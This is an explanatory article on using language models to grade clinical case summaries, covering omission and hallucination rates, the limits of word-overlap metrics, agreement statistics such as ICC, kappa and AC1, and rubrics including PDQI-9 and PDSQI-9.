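# Using language models to grade clinical case summaries: rubrics, rating scales and agreement with clinicians

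## Clinical summaries and why models are used to grade them

A clinical summary condenses a medical record, or a conversation between a clinician and a patient, for someone who has to act on it. Hospitals increasingly produce these summaries with large language models (LLMs), programs like the ones behind ChatGPT that generate text in reply to written instructions. LLMs nearly always write fluently, but fluency is little evidence that a summary contains the right facts, so someone has to check it. More and more often, another LLM does the checking. Developers give it the summary and a rubric, which consists of written criteria and scoring rules, and it returns a grade. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge.

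### The texts

The notes or transcript behind a summary are its source record, which varies widely in size. Some summaries draw on years of notes to spare a physician from reading them all before seeing the patient, a task called chart review. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that produces such summaries for heart failure. The system queries the record with a fixed list of disease-specific questions and links key details to the documents they came from. In a pilot study, physicians who used these summaries often finished chart review faster, with no loss of accuracy.

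A brief hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened between admission and discharge, and the next doctor may read little else. Some systems write only this part, and only for one specialty, as in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*. Emergency departments write a shorter document, the encounter summary, for patients they send home.

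For notes drafted from recorded consultations, software transcribes the conversation and a model turns the transcript into a note, with no earlier document to draw on. In the 450 pairs of transcripts and notes that doctors reviewed for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), the average transcript had about 110 sentences and the average note only 29.

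Medical students write summary statements, which present a patient in one to three sentences. Teachers set the exercise because doing it well requires students to decide which findings matter. In *Automatic analysis of summary statements in virtual patients*, Hege, Kiesewetter and Adler (2020) graded such statements with an existing rubric that covers factual accuracy, medical terminology, qualifying terms such as "acute" or "unilateral", and how far the chosen findings narrow the possible diagnoses. Their software was hand-built, but Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) later used language models to score 122 statements from the same collection in *Large language model-based automated scoring of clinical summary statements in medical training*. Grades on these statements give students feedback on their reasoning, whereas grades on hospital summaries bear on patient care.

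### An invented case

Suppose a 68-year-old comes into hospital with pneumonia. The source record lists a penicillin allergy. The patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and the team stops it on day two. Kidney function worsens during the stay. A language model drafts this summary:

> This 68-year-old presented with pneumonia and improved on antibiotics. The patient continued home warfarin throughout the stay. Kidney function worsened over the same days.

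The draft leaves out the allergy and gets the warfarin wrong. It is short, orderly and easy to read, and nothing in it would alert a doctor who had not seen the record to either error.

### Four qualities and two failures

Rubrics usually split quality into attributes and score each one separately. Four attributes recur. Relevance is how closely the content bears on the clinical task. Completeness is how fully the summary covers the information the reader needs. Coherence is fluency and logical order. Factual accuracy is faithfulness to the source record, which may differ from the truth about the patient. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) points out that records can contain conflicting or incorrect information. A summary may therefore repeat a charting error and still be faithful to the record. The invented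 draft does well on coherence and relevance but badly on completeness and factual accuracy.

Rubrics differ in how they define and divide their criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines relevance as pertinence to the question, context or task. *DistillNote* (2025) defines it as coverage of essential medical details, which most other rubrics would call completeness. *AgenticSum* (2026) scores hallucination and factual consistency separately, while many rubrics use a single score for both. Two studies that each report a good result on "relevance" may therefore have measured different things, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing the scores.

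An omission is clinically important information in the source record that the summary leaves out. Graders have to judge importance because every summary leaves out nearly all of the record. In *CARE* (2026), two clinicians independently identified omissions using this definition. Their agreement was 0.85 for hospital courses and 0.72 for consultation notes, on a score where 1 means they flagged exactly the same items. That is respectable, but it also means that neither human nor model graders have a fully agreed list of omissions to work from.

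A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source record does not support. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, used the word more narrowly, for statements whose correct version appears nowhere in the source. They called a statement that the source contradicts an inaccuracy, which would include the warfarin error. Asgari and colleagues, by contrast, counted negations as one type of hallucination.

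The most quoted error rates come from Williams and colleagues, who randomly selected 100 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They had GPT-4 condense each clinician's note, typically about 800 words long, into a summary of about 235 words. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary section by section, and a senior physician resolved any disagreements they could not settle. The reviewers found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors. Omissions were concentrated in the physical examination, where GPT-4 left out findings such as a heart murmur or a laceration. Hallucinations were most common in the plan, including eleven instances of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged.

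Most of the errors were minor. A senior physician scored each one for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the mean was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible. In the worst, the summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. This error arose because software had removed identifying details from the notes and the model filled the gaps with guesses. Such guesses were the most common type of hallucination, with 15 cases. They are a reason to discount the 42% somewhat, because live records don't have these gaps. The model was also a version from June 2023 that has long been superseded.

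Newer work suggests that omissions persist. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software ranked the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 model-written hospital courses, and two board-certified clinicians reviewed them independently. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 courses. This rate is higher than the earlier 47% partly because the software had shown the clinicians where to look.

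Rates also depend on the unit of counting. Asgari and colleagues reported hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences, percentages that look very different from Williams's. Across the 450 notes, that is one hallucinated sentence in every two or three notes and nearly four omitted sentences per note. The doctors rated 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. Omissions still accounted for more of the major errors, 286 against 84, because they were so much more numerous. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review from September 2026, notes that leaving out a contraindication may do as much harm as inventing a fact, and the missing penicillin allergy is an example of such an omission.

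### Why word overlap does not settle quality

Automatic scoring of summaries long predates LLM judges. The traditional method measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary, usually written by a clinician. ROUGE is a family of such measures. A common variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It then calculates what share of each text the sequence makes up and combines the two shares into a score between 0 and 1.

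If the reference sentence is "team stopped warfarin on day two", the false sentence "team continued warfarin on day two" scores 0.83 because it shares five of the six words, in order. The true sentence "anticoagulation ceased from the second hospital day" scores 0.15 because it shares only the word "day".

BERTScore was designed to give credit for synonyms. It uses a smaller language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text. In *ReEvalMed* (2025), which tested measures on radiology reports, ROUGE-L penalised harmless changes of wording. BERTScore tolerated those changes but also failed to penalise clinically significant errors enough.

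Word counts cannot detect some defects. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) planted known errors in clinical notes. Moving a sentence from the assessment and plan into the patient's history, where it misleads, did not change the score on a ROUGE variant that counts single words, because every word was still there. Deleting text at random lowered the same score by 0.081, so the measure does respond to some damage.

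The reference summary is also a problem, because it is only one of many acceptable summaries. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* gives this as a reason why overlap scores tracked expert scores poorly. Often no reference exists. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* summarised records for radiologists and had only the source record to compare the summaries against. In that comparison, a measure of shared words marks a summary down for being shorter than its source, even though a summary is meant to be shorter.

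ROUGE and BERTScore can rank summaries in the opposite order from clinicians. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, model-written notes scored higher than physicians' notes on both metrics. Clinicians who rated both sets of notes on five-point scales scored the physicians' notes higher on every quality, including correctness (4.90 against 4.52) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

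The older measures still have some value, and the evidence that LLM judges improve on them is uneven. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* found a wide gap, though it graded answers rather than summaries. The correlation with physicians' scores was 0.33 for ROUGE-L, 0.41 for BERTScore and 0.76 for a GPT-4 judge. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap in *MedHELM*, which compared a jury of three language models with clinicians on 56 outputs. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury reached 0.47, BERTScore 0.44 and ROUGE-L 0.36, while clinicians reached 0.43 with one another. On the 31 outputs that were consultation notes, ROUGE-L did better than the jury, 0.45 against 0.31. With so few notes, the uncertainty on both figures runs from zero to about 0.7, so this reversal may be due to chance, as may the jury's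 narrow lead over BERTScore across all 56 outputs. The stronger argument for an LLM judge is that it can be given the source record and asked about the allergy.

### Why not ask physicians?

Hospitals do ask clinicians to grade summaries, and expert review remains the standard against which researchers test other methods. At Ghent University Hospital, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert set up an expert-driven method for assessing summaries of discharge letters because automated measures often miss clinical relevance and safety. But expert time is scarce. A physician needs around ten minutes to grade one summary, and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, sets the minimum at two independent experts. Reviewers also need training in the rubric, or their scores diverge. Croxford and colleagues note the irony that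 evaluating tools meant to relieve clinicians takes up more of their time.

Clinician review also goes out of date when the software changes. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to review notes from 25 consultations under 18 versions of the software, with two doctors on every note and a senior clinician to resolve disagreements. One rewrite of the model's instructions cut major omissions across the 25 notes from 24 to 10. Another change, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing, seemed sensible but led to 25 major hallucinations, against 4 without the extra step. A hospital cannot tell in advance whether a change will make the notes better or worse. Few hospitals could assemble 50 doctors each time a supplier updates a product, but a model judge grades a summary in seconds.

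### What goes into a judge and what comes out

The judge usually receives instructions, the source record, the summary and the rubric, and returns a number for each attribute, sometimes with reasons. The judge in *DistillNote* scored one attribute at a time from 1 to 5, using a prompt that contained the original note, the summary, a definition of the attribute and a few graded examples. Other judges choose the better of two summaries or assign a label such as "safe".

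Some judges receive a clinician's reference summary instead of the record. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), the judge compared each summary with such a reference and scored its coverage, accuracy and usability from 1 to 5. In a separate step, it broke the summary into up to 60 claims and labelled each one as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the reference. The judge doesn't have to search a long record this way, but a true detail that the clinician left out gets the same "not addressed" label as an invented one. If both the summary and the reference omit a penicillin allergy, the comparison will not reveal the omission.

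A sound judge model with access to the record might score the summary of the pneumonia case 5 for coherence and 2 for both completeness and factual accuracy, with the allergy and the warfarin listed as the reasons.

### How common the practice is

Li and colleagues searched five databases for healthcare studies that used an LLM judge and appeared between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 134, of which seven were from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The largest group, 54 studies, was about clinical decision support. Another 28 were about processing clinical text, and 21 of those concerned documentation, which includes notes and summaries. The true total is probably higher, because the search found only papers with a phrase such as "LLM-as-a-judge" in the title or abstract.

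Most of these judges were general-purpose models working from written instructions. Of the 134 studies, 132 used prompt design, while only 10 trained a model further for the task and 18 combined several judgments into one. Ninety studies used OpenAI's models as judges, and the most common judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model used in 34 studies. Much of the published evidence on how well judges agree with clinicians therefore comes from models several generations older than those a hospital would now buy.

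## How agreement between a model and clinicians is measured

To test a model that grades summaries, researchers have clinicians grade the same summaries and then calculate how closely the two sets of scores match. They can choose from half a dozen statistics, and the same scores may show excellent agreement on one and very poor agreement on another. Li and colleagues compared published results and found a median of 0.83 across 13 studies that reported raw agreement, 0.78 across 10 that reported Cohen's kappa, and 0.69 across 13 that reported a correlation. The three statistics measure different things, so the lower median for correlation does not show that those studies had worse models.

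### Same order, different scores

Exact agreement is the share of summaries to which the model and the clinician give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it treats a 4 against a 5 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. It also includes matches that happen by chance. If two raters each give only 4s and 5s, in equal numbers, they will match about half the time even if they assign the scores at random.

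Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves and Spearman's uses their ranks. Both run from -1 to 1.

Suppose a clinician gives four summaries the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives the same summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect (1.00), but exact agreement is zero. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise against using correlation to measure agreement for this reason. A judge that always scores one point too high can still show a hospital which of two software versions writes better summaries, because both versions benefit equally. But if the hospital holds back every summary scoring below 3, the judge would stop only one of these four, while the clinician would have stopped two.

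The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) comes in versions for both jobs. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the thing rated, a constant bias of the rater, and noise. Let S be the variance (the usual measure of spread) that comes from real differences between summaries, B the variance that comes from the raters' biases, and N the variance of the noise. Then:

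absolute-agreement ICC = S / (S + B + N)

consistency ICC = S / (S + N)

In the example, each rater's four scores have a variance of 1.67. The raters' averages are 2.5 and 3.5, which have a variance of 0.5. There is no noise, because the gap is exactly one point every time. The consistency ICC is therefore 1.67 / 1.67 = 1.00, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both whenever raters differ systematically, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of bias.

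Some studies of language models as clinical judges measure agreement with the consistency form of the intraclass correlation, which ignores any constant difference between raters' scores. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used this form to compare several models with physicians. GPT-4o and Mixtral 8×22B, an open model, both had a correlation of 0.73, but Mixtral typically scored summaries one point higher than the physicians did, while GPT-4o's median difference from them was zero.

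### One rating or an average

An ICC can describe a single rating or the average of several. Averages are steadier, so the averaged figure is higher, sometimes very much higher. For two ratings the conversion is:

single = averaged / (2 - averaged)

The best judge that Croxford and colleagues tested reached an ICC of 0.818 on the averaged form, which converts to 0.69 on the single-rater form. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* classifies an ICC between 0.75 and 0.9 as good and one between 0.5 and 0.75 as moderate, so the conversion lowers the judge's agreement from good to moderate.

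For k ratings, the single figure is averaged / (k - (k - 1) × averaged), and the gap grows with k. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 participants rated the accuracy of the same six items. The single-rating ICC was 0.31 and the averaged one was 0.99. (The single figure was also of the stricter, absolute-agreement kind, but averaging accounts for most of the difference.)

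In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had models score students' summary statements five times. With no examples in its instructions, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.92 across the five runs, but a Fleiss' kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond chance among several raters, of only 0.59. One explanation is that 0.92 is the ICC for the average of the five runs' scores, whereas the ICC for a single run is about 0.70. Some of the remaining gap probably arises because the ICC penalises near misses less than kappa does. Stadler and colleagues suggest instead that gaps like this reflect an offset between the models' scoring scale and the experts', but a constant offset would be the same on every run and could not make the runs disagree with one another.

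*Intraclass correlations* (1979), the classic paper on the subject, distinguished six forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (2016), Koo and Li count ten and ask researchers to state which one they used. An ICC is almost impossible to interpret without that information.

### How pooling inflates the ICC

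Because the ICC is a ratio, it depends on how varied the summaries are as well as on how well the raters score them. Suppose the same judge, which always scores one point too high, grades four summaries that the clinician scores 3, 3, 4 and 4. The absolute-agreement ICC falls from 0.77 to 0.40, although the judge's error is unchanged. Geijer and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an ICC needs at least 30 varied items and three raters.

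The same dependence can work in a judge's favour. Some attributes get higher marks than others almost regardless of the summary. Suppose a clinician and a judge score four summaries on readability, where model-written text usually does well, and on synthesis, where in this example it does badly:

| Attribute and rater | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C | Summary D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, clinician | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
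| Readability, judge | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Synthesis, clinician | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Synthesis, judge | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Within readability and within synthesis, the correlation and the consistency ICC between the judge's scores and the clinician's are both zero. But pooling all eight pairs of scores gives a consistency ICC of 0.90. The pooled figure is high because the judge and the clinician both score the summaries high on readability and low on synthesis, and the judge could have produced the same scores without seeing any of the summaries.

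Croxford and colleagues tested their judges on 40 summaries and reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.85 for the best judge's agreement with clinicians. Forty pairs of scores would produce a wider interval, roughly 0.66 to 0.90, so they almost certainly pooled scores across attributes. The pooled figure can't show whether the judge agreed with clinicians within each attribute.

Calculating and publishing agreement separately for each attribute shows differences that an average can hide. Stadler and colleagues did this when they compared models with experts. Mistral 7B, a small open model prompted without examples, had an average agreement of 0.52 across six rubric items, but its agreement was 0.88 on the use of qualifying terms and 0.04 on whether the statement identified the patient.

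### Agreement beyond chance

Many rubric items have only two outcomes, such as pass and fail, and here luck is a bigger problem. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (p - e) / (1 - e)

Here p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, which is the product of the two raters' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

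Suppose a clinician and a judge each grade 100 summaries on one pass/fail item:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician passes | 90 | 5 |
| Clinician fails | 5 | 0 |

Suppose a model and a clinician each grade the same 100 summaries as pass or fail, and each passes 95. If they agree on 90 summaries, their observed agreement is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 - 0.905) / (1 - 0.905) = -0.05, slightly worse than chance.

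Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, to avoid it. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance:

e = 2q(1 - q)

where q is the average of the two pass rates. The thinking is that raters guess only when they are unsure, so chance should explain little of the agreement when nearly every summary clearly passes. In the example, q is 0.95 and e is 0.095, and AC1 comes to (0.90 - 0.095) / (1 - 0.095) = 0.89. When passes and fails are equally common, the two coefficients coincide.

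Kappa can differ between real sets of ratings even when the raw agreement is the same. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders. One pair agreed on 17 of 19 patients for each of two diagnoses, antisocial and depressive personality disorder. Kappa was 0.44 for antisocial and 0.60 for depressive, only because the pair agreed on one positive case of antisocial disorder and two of depressive disorder. AC1 was almost the same for both, at 0.87 and 0.86. Wongpakaran and colleagues conclude that AC1 is superior, though Gwet is one of them.

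The case against kappa is weaker when the goal is to catch bad summaries. In the example, the judge and the clinician each failed five of the 100 summaries, but they failed none of the same ones. The judge would therefore be useless to a hospital that wants to catch bad summaries. Its kappa of -0.05 reflects this, even though its AC1 is 0.89. A judge that passed all 100 summaries without reading them would have an even higher AC1 of 0.95, but a kappa of 0.

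Many researchers describe agreement using a scale by Landis and Koch, which labels anything above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. They devised the scale for kappa, and Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate for AC1.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it swings widely when failures are rare. If the judge had failed two of the five summaries the clinician failed, and still failed five in all, kappa would have risen from -0.05 to 0.37. The four counts in the table are the most useful thing a study can publish, because readers can calculate either coefficient from them and see how few failures the result is based on.

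### Partial credit on longer scales

On a five-point scale, a disagreement of one point should usually count less than a disagreement of four. Weighted kappa and AC2, the weighted version of AC1, give partial credit for near misses, so they can be higher than the rate of exact agreement. In the study by Stadler and colleagues, Mistral Large gave the same score as the experts 77% of the time, while its average on AC1 and AC2 was 0.85.

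Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, alpha measures disagreement as the squared difference between two ratings. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which helps when each clinician grades only some of the summaries. It also penalises a constant bias. Alpha is 0.71 in the example with the generous judge, and it was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for Mixtral, although both models had a consistency ICC of 0.73. When failures are rare, alpha behaves like kappa, and it is also -0.05 for the 100 summaries above.

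Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting at least two coefficients. This helps only if studies report both even when they disagree. Croxford and colleagues reported an AC2 of 0.83 and an alpha of 0.68 for their best judge, alongside the ICC, so readers can see how much the measured agreement depends on the coefficient.

### Which clinician counts as right

All of these statistics compare the judge's score with a human score, but clinicians often differ. Suppose three clinicians give a summary 2, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. A study might use one clinician's score as the reference, but then the judge has to match that person's scoring habits as well as assess the summary's quality. It might use the median, which is 3, or the majority score, though these three scores have no majority. It might also count the judge as correct if it matches any of the clinicians, but then a judge that picked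 scores at random would be right 60% of the time.

How reliable a judge appears can depend on whether it has to match at least one expert or the majority. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

Taking the median or average of physicians' scores evens out individual quirks, so a model judge may match the median of seven physicians more closely than any two of those physicians match each other. This doesn't show that the judge grades better than a physician. A fair comparison would leave out each physician in turn and measure how closely that physician and the judge each match the median of the other six.

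In some studies, the experts agree on a single score through discussion. Stadler and colleagues used scores from experts who had practised on 25 statements, rated the full set independently and then resolved their differences. Discussion corrects slips, but Geijer and colleagues warn that the more experienced rater may dominate it. Unless the study also reports the original scores, readers can't see how much the experts disagreed, which is evidence of how hard the grading was.

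### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers usually compare a model's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other, as *MedHELM* did for its jury of models. This benchmark is sensible because no one can expect a model to agree closely with clinicians who disagree among themselves. But it is easier to meet when the clinicians agree poorly because they had a vague rubric or too little time. The two figures must also measure the same kind of agreement, so an ICC averaged over seven physicians should not be the benchmark for an ICC that compares two ratings.

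Close agreement establishes only reliability, which is how consistently raters give the same scores. Validity is how well the scores measure what they are supposed to measure, and it needs evidence from outside the ratings. In the earlier example, the pneumonia summary wrongly says the patient stayed on warfarin. Three hurried clinicians might find the summary clear and plausible and give it 5 for accuracy without opening the record. A judge that also gave it 5 would agree with them perfectly, but the summary would still mislead the next doctor about the warfarin.

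A model can grade consistently across repeated runs and still disagree with clinicians. In one set-up that Stadler and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 gave identical scores on all five runs, yet its agreement with the experts averaged 0.63 and was only 0.33 on the use of qualifying terms.

Researchers can get outside evidence about a judge by deliberately altering material, so that they know the right answer in advance, and checking whether the judge notices. A judge's results on ordinary material are a poor guide to how well it will do on this test. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, checked medical concepts rather than summaries. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on the altered ones.

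## Writing the rubric

A language model and a clinician can agree closely on a score and both overlook a patient's penicillin allergy if no criterion in the rubric covers it. Rubrics can be fixed or case-specific. A fixed rubric applies the same criteria, such as accuracy and organisation, to every summary. A case-specific rubric has criteria for one patient's case, usually facts that the summary must contain.

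### From PDQI-9 to PDSQI-9

PDSQI-9, the most important fixed rubric for model-written summaries, is based on PDQI-9, a rubric for notes that doctors write themselves. *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (Stetson, Bakken and colleagues, 2012) refined an earlier instrument into nine items. Thirty-one physicians used it to rate admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.83.

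Raters using PDQI-9 score a note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on nine attributes: accurate, up-to-date, internally consistent, thorough, succinct, useful, comprehensible, organized and synthesized. Each attribute has a one-line description of an ideal note. A thorough note, for instance, is "complete and documents all of the issues of importance to the patient". Some of these descriptions are hard to apply. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* dropped "useful" because it was unclear what "extremely relevant" meant.

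The good results of 2012 did not carry over everywhere. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, had emergency physicians and nurses rate 220 emergency notes, with two raters for each. The correlation between the two raters was 0.07, and the scores could not separate good notes from poor ones. Yet the rubric looked excellent on another common statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how strongly the scores on different attributes rise and fall together. For k attributes with an average correlation of r between them, and similar spreads:

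alpha = kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

Walker and colleagues found an internal consistency (alpha) of 0.93, which for nine attributes means an average correlation between attributes of about 0.60. A rater who likes a note may score it higher on all nine, and that alone raises alpha. Another rater may dislike the same note and score it lower on all nine. High internal consistency is therefore little evidence that two raters would give a note the same score.

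As the previous section showed, a low ICC can also mean that the notes were all similar. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, a 2026 evaluation, two groups of raters applied a modified PDQI-9 to notes that software had drafted from consultations. Their scores were within one point of each other at least 96% of the time on every attribute, but the ICCs ranged from -0.07 to 0.35, probably because most notes scored near the top.

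Model-written text raised a different problem because some of the items assumed a human author. The item "synthesized", for example, asked whether a note reflected its author's understanding of the patient and ability to plan care. Researchers still adjust this item themselves. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, published in November 2026, reworded it to ask whether the note reflected the clinician's own understanding of the patient, and dropped the item "up-to-date". A summary of many documents also needs checks that a doctor's note about one visit does not, such as whether the reader can find the source of each statement.

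*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced PDSQI-9 to fill these gaps. Its developers settled the content through a three-round semi-Delphi process. This is a looser version of the Delphi process, in which experts comment on a draft, see what the others think and revise it over several rounds. According to Lammert (2025), in *CU Researcher Introducing a New Standard for Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization*, the panel included clinicians, data scientists and technologists, and tried to word the questions so that different people would read them the same way.

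The panel removed "up-to-date" and "internally consistent", added "cited" and "stigmatizing", and kept the other seven names. The attributes fit the four broad qualities only roughly:

| PDSQI-9 attribute | What the grader looks for | Broad quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Correct references to the source notes | Factual accuracy |
| Accurate | No incorrect information | Factual accuracy |
| Thorough | No important omissions | Completeness |
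| Useful | Content and detail suited to the intended reader | Relevance |
| Organized | Logical order and grouping | Coherence |
| Comprehensible | Clear language that the reader knows | Coherence |
| Succinct | No redundancy | Relevance and coherence |
| Synthesized | Connections between events, where the case calls for them | Partly coherence |
| Stigmatizing | Language that demeans the patient | None of the four |

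"Synthesized" requires clinical reasoning as well as coherence. A well-organized summary can still fail to connect worsening kidney function with the drug that may have caused it.

The larger change was in the anchors, the descriptions of what earns each score. PDQI-9 asks how far a note resembles an ideal, while several PDSQI-9 items have graders look for particular errors. "Thorough" distinguishes pertinent omissions, meaning facts the reader needs, from potentially pertinent ones:

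- 5: no omissions of either kind
- 4: some potentially pertinent omissions
- 3: one pertinent omission
- 2: one pertinent omission and several potentially pertinent ones
- 1: more than one pertinent omission

The anchors for "accurate" rank errors by severity. A summary scores 5 if the reader can trace every statement to the notes. It scores 4 if a statement has the wrong source or timing but is otherwise factual, and 3 if a statement comes from the notes but appears in the wrong context, for example, if the summary gives a more specific diagnosis than the notes support. One major fabrication or falsification lowers the score to 2, and several lower it to 1.

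This is much easier to apply than "extremely thorough", but graders still have to decide which omissions are pertinent, and the scale treats all pertinent omissions alike. A summary whose only fault is a missing penicillin allergy gets 3 out of 5, the same score as one whose only fault is a far less dangerous omission.

### Testing PDSQI-9 on physicians

The developers started from 1.8 million visits to UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, and chose 200 patients from 11 specialties, each with at least three earlier visits. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, wrote the summaries. Seven physicians trained on the rubric and then reviewed the summaries independently. They completed 779 reviews of the 200 summaries, almost four per summary, and answered 8,329 questions. Each review took about ten minutes, for a total of about 130 hours.

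The main result was an ICC of 0.867 for the average of several physicians' scores. By the conversion given earlier, the ICC for a single physician is about 0.48 if the average covers all seven physicians, and about 0.62 if it covers four. Krippendorff's alpha, which applies to individual ratings, was 0.575. A hospital that asks one physician to grade a summary with PDSQI-9 should therefore expect moderate reliability. The published 95% confidence interval for the ICC, 0.867 to 0.868, is much too narrow for a sample of 200 summaries.

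How much this matters depends on the size of the disagreements. Lammert reports that the developers accepted a 4 against a 5, but regarded a 1 against a 5 as a breakdown. Accepting one-point differences is reasonable when comparing two products over many summaries. It is less suitable for the accuracy item, where one point separates a summary with a major falsification (a 2) from one without (a 3).

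Internal consistency was 0.879, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.45 between attributes. The developers also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of attributes whose scores move together. They found four groups, which they named organization, clarity, accuracy and utility. Together, these explained 58% of the variation in scores, so the nine scores partly overlap. But replacing them with four would be a mistake, because the groups leave 42% of the variation unexplained and none is named for completeness. Longer notes scored slightly lower on "succinct" (a correlation of -0.20) and "organized" (-0.19), as expected, but both correlations are weak.

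The last test was discriminant validity, here meaning whether scores separate high-quality summaries from low-quality ones, and they did. Any usable rubric should pass this test, and PDQI-9 had passed a similar one in 2012 before it failed in emergency medicine. Everyday documents may differ much less than these extremes. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, from October 2026, describes a newer fixed rubric that condenses 43 criteria into 12 items. When five physicians tried it on 20 discharge summaries, the middle half of the overall scores fell between 75% and 83%. A hospital choosing between two competent products needs a rubric that can separate summaries within a similarly narrow range, and comparing good summaries with bad ones cannot show whether PDSQI-9 does.

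### Criteria for a single case

PDQI-9 has no items that check for particular components of a note, such as the reason for admission. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* describes this as a strength because it lets one rubric serve many specialties. Case-specific rubrics are less general. To write one, someone reads the record, decides what a good summary of it must contain, and writes each requirement as a separate item.

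A clinician or a model may write the rubric. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test of medical answers, physicians wrote yes/no criteria for 2,500 cases. In a pilot, short lists missed core content and long ones included minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so the team fixed the number at 30. The lists combined requirements for the individual patient with shared ones, such as those on safety and communication. About 42% of the criteria appeared in only one case.

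Most schemes also give each criterion a weight for its clinical importance. The usual score is the share of the available points that the summary earns:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × credit) / (sum of weights)

A summary gets 1 for each criterion it meets and 0 for each it doesn't, though some graders allow fractions. *ClinConsensus* doesn't weight its criteria, so missing an allergy lowers the score as much as missing a courtesy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such a score can't replace a safety audit.

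Some rubrics deduct points for harmful statements. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), also a test of medical answers, gives each criterion a weight from -10 to +10, and the maximum score is the sum of the positive weights. Yan and colleagues used a small language model to turn physicians' advice into criteria, and two physicians approved more than 90% of the 292 criteria they checked.

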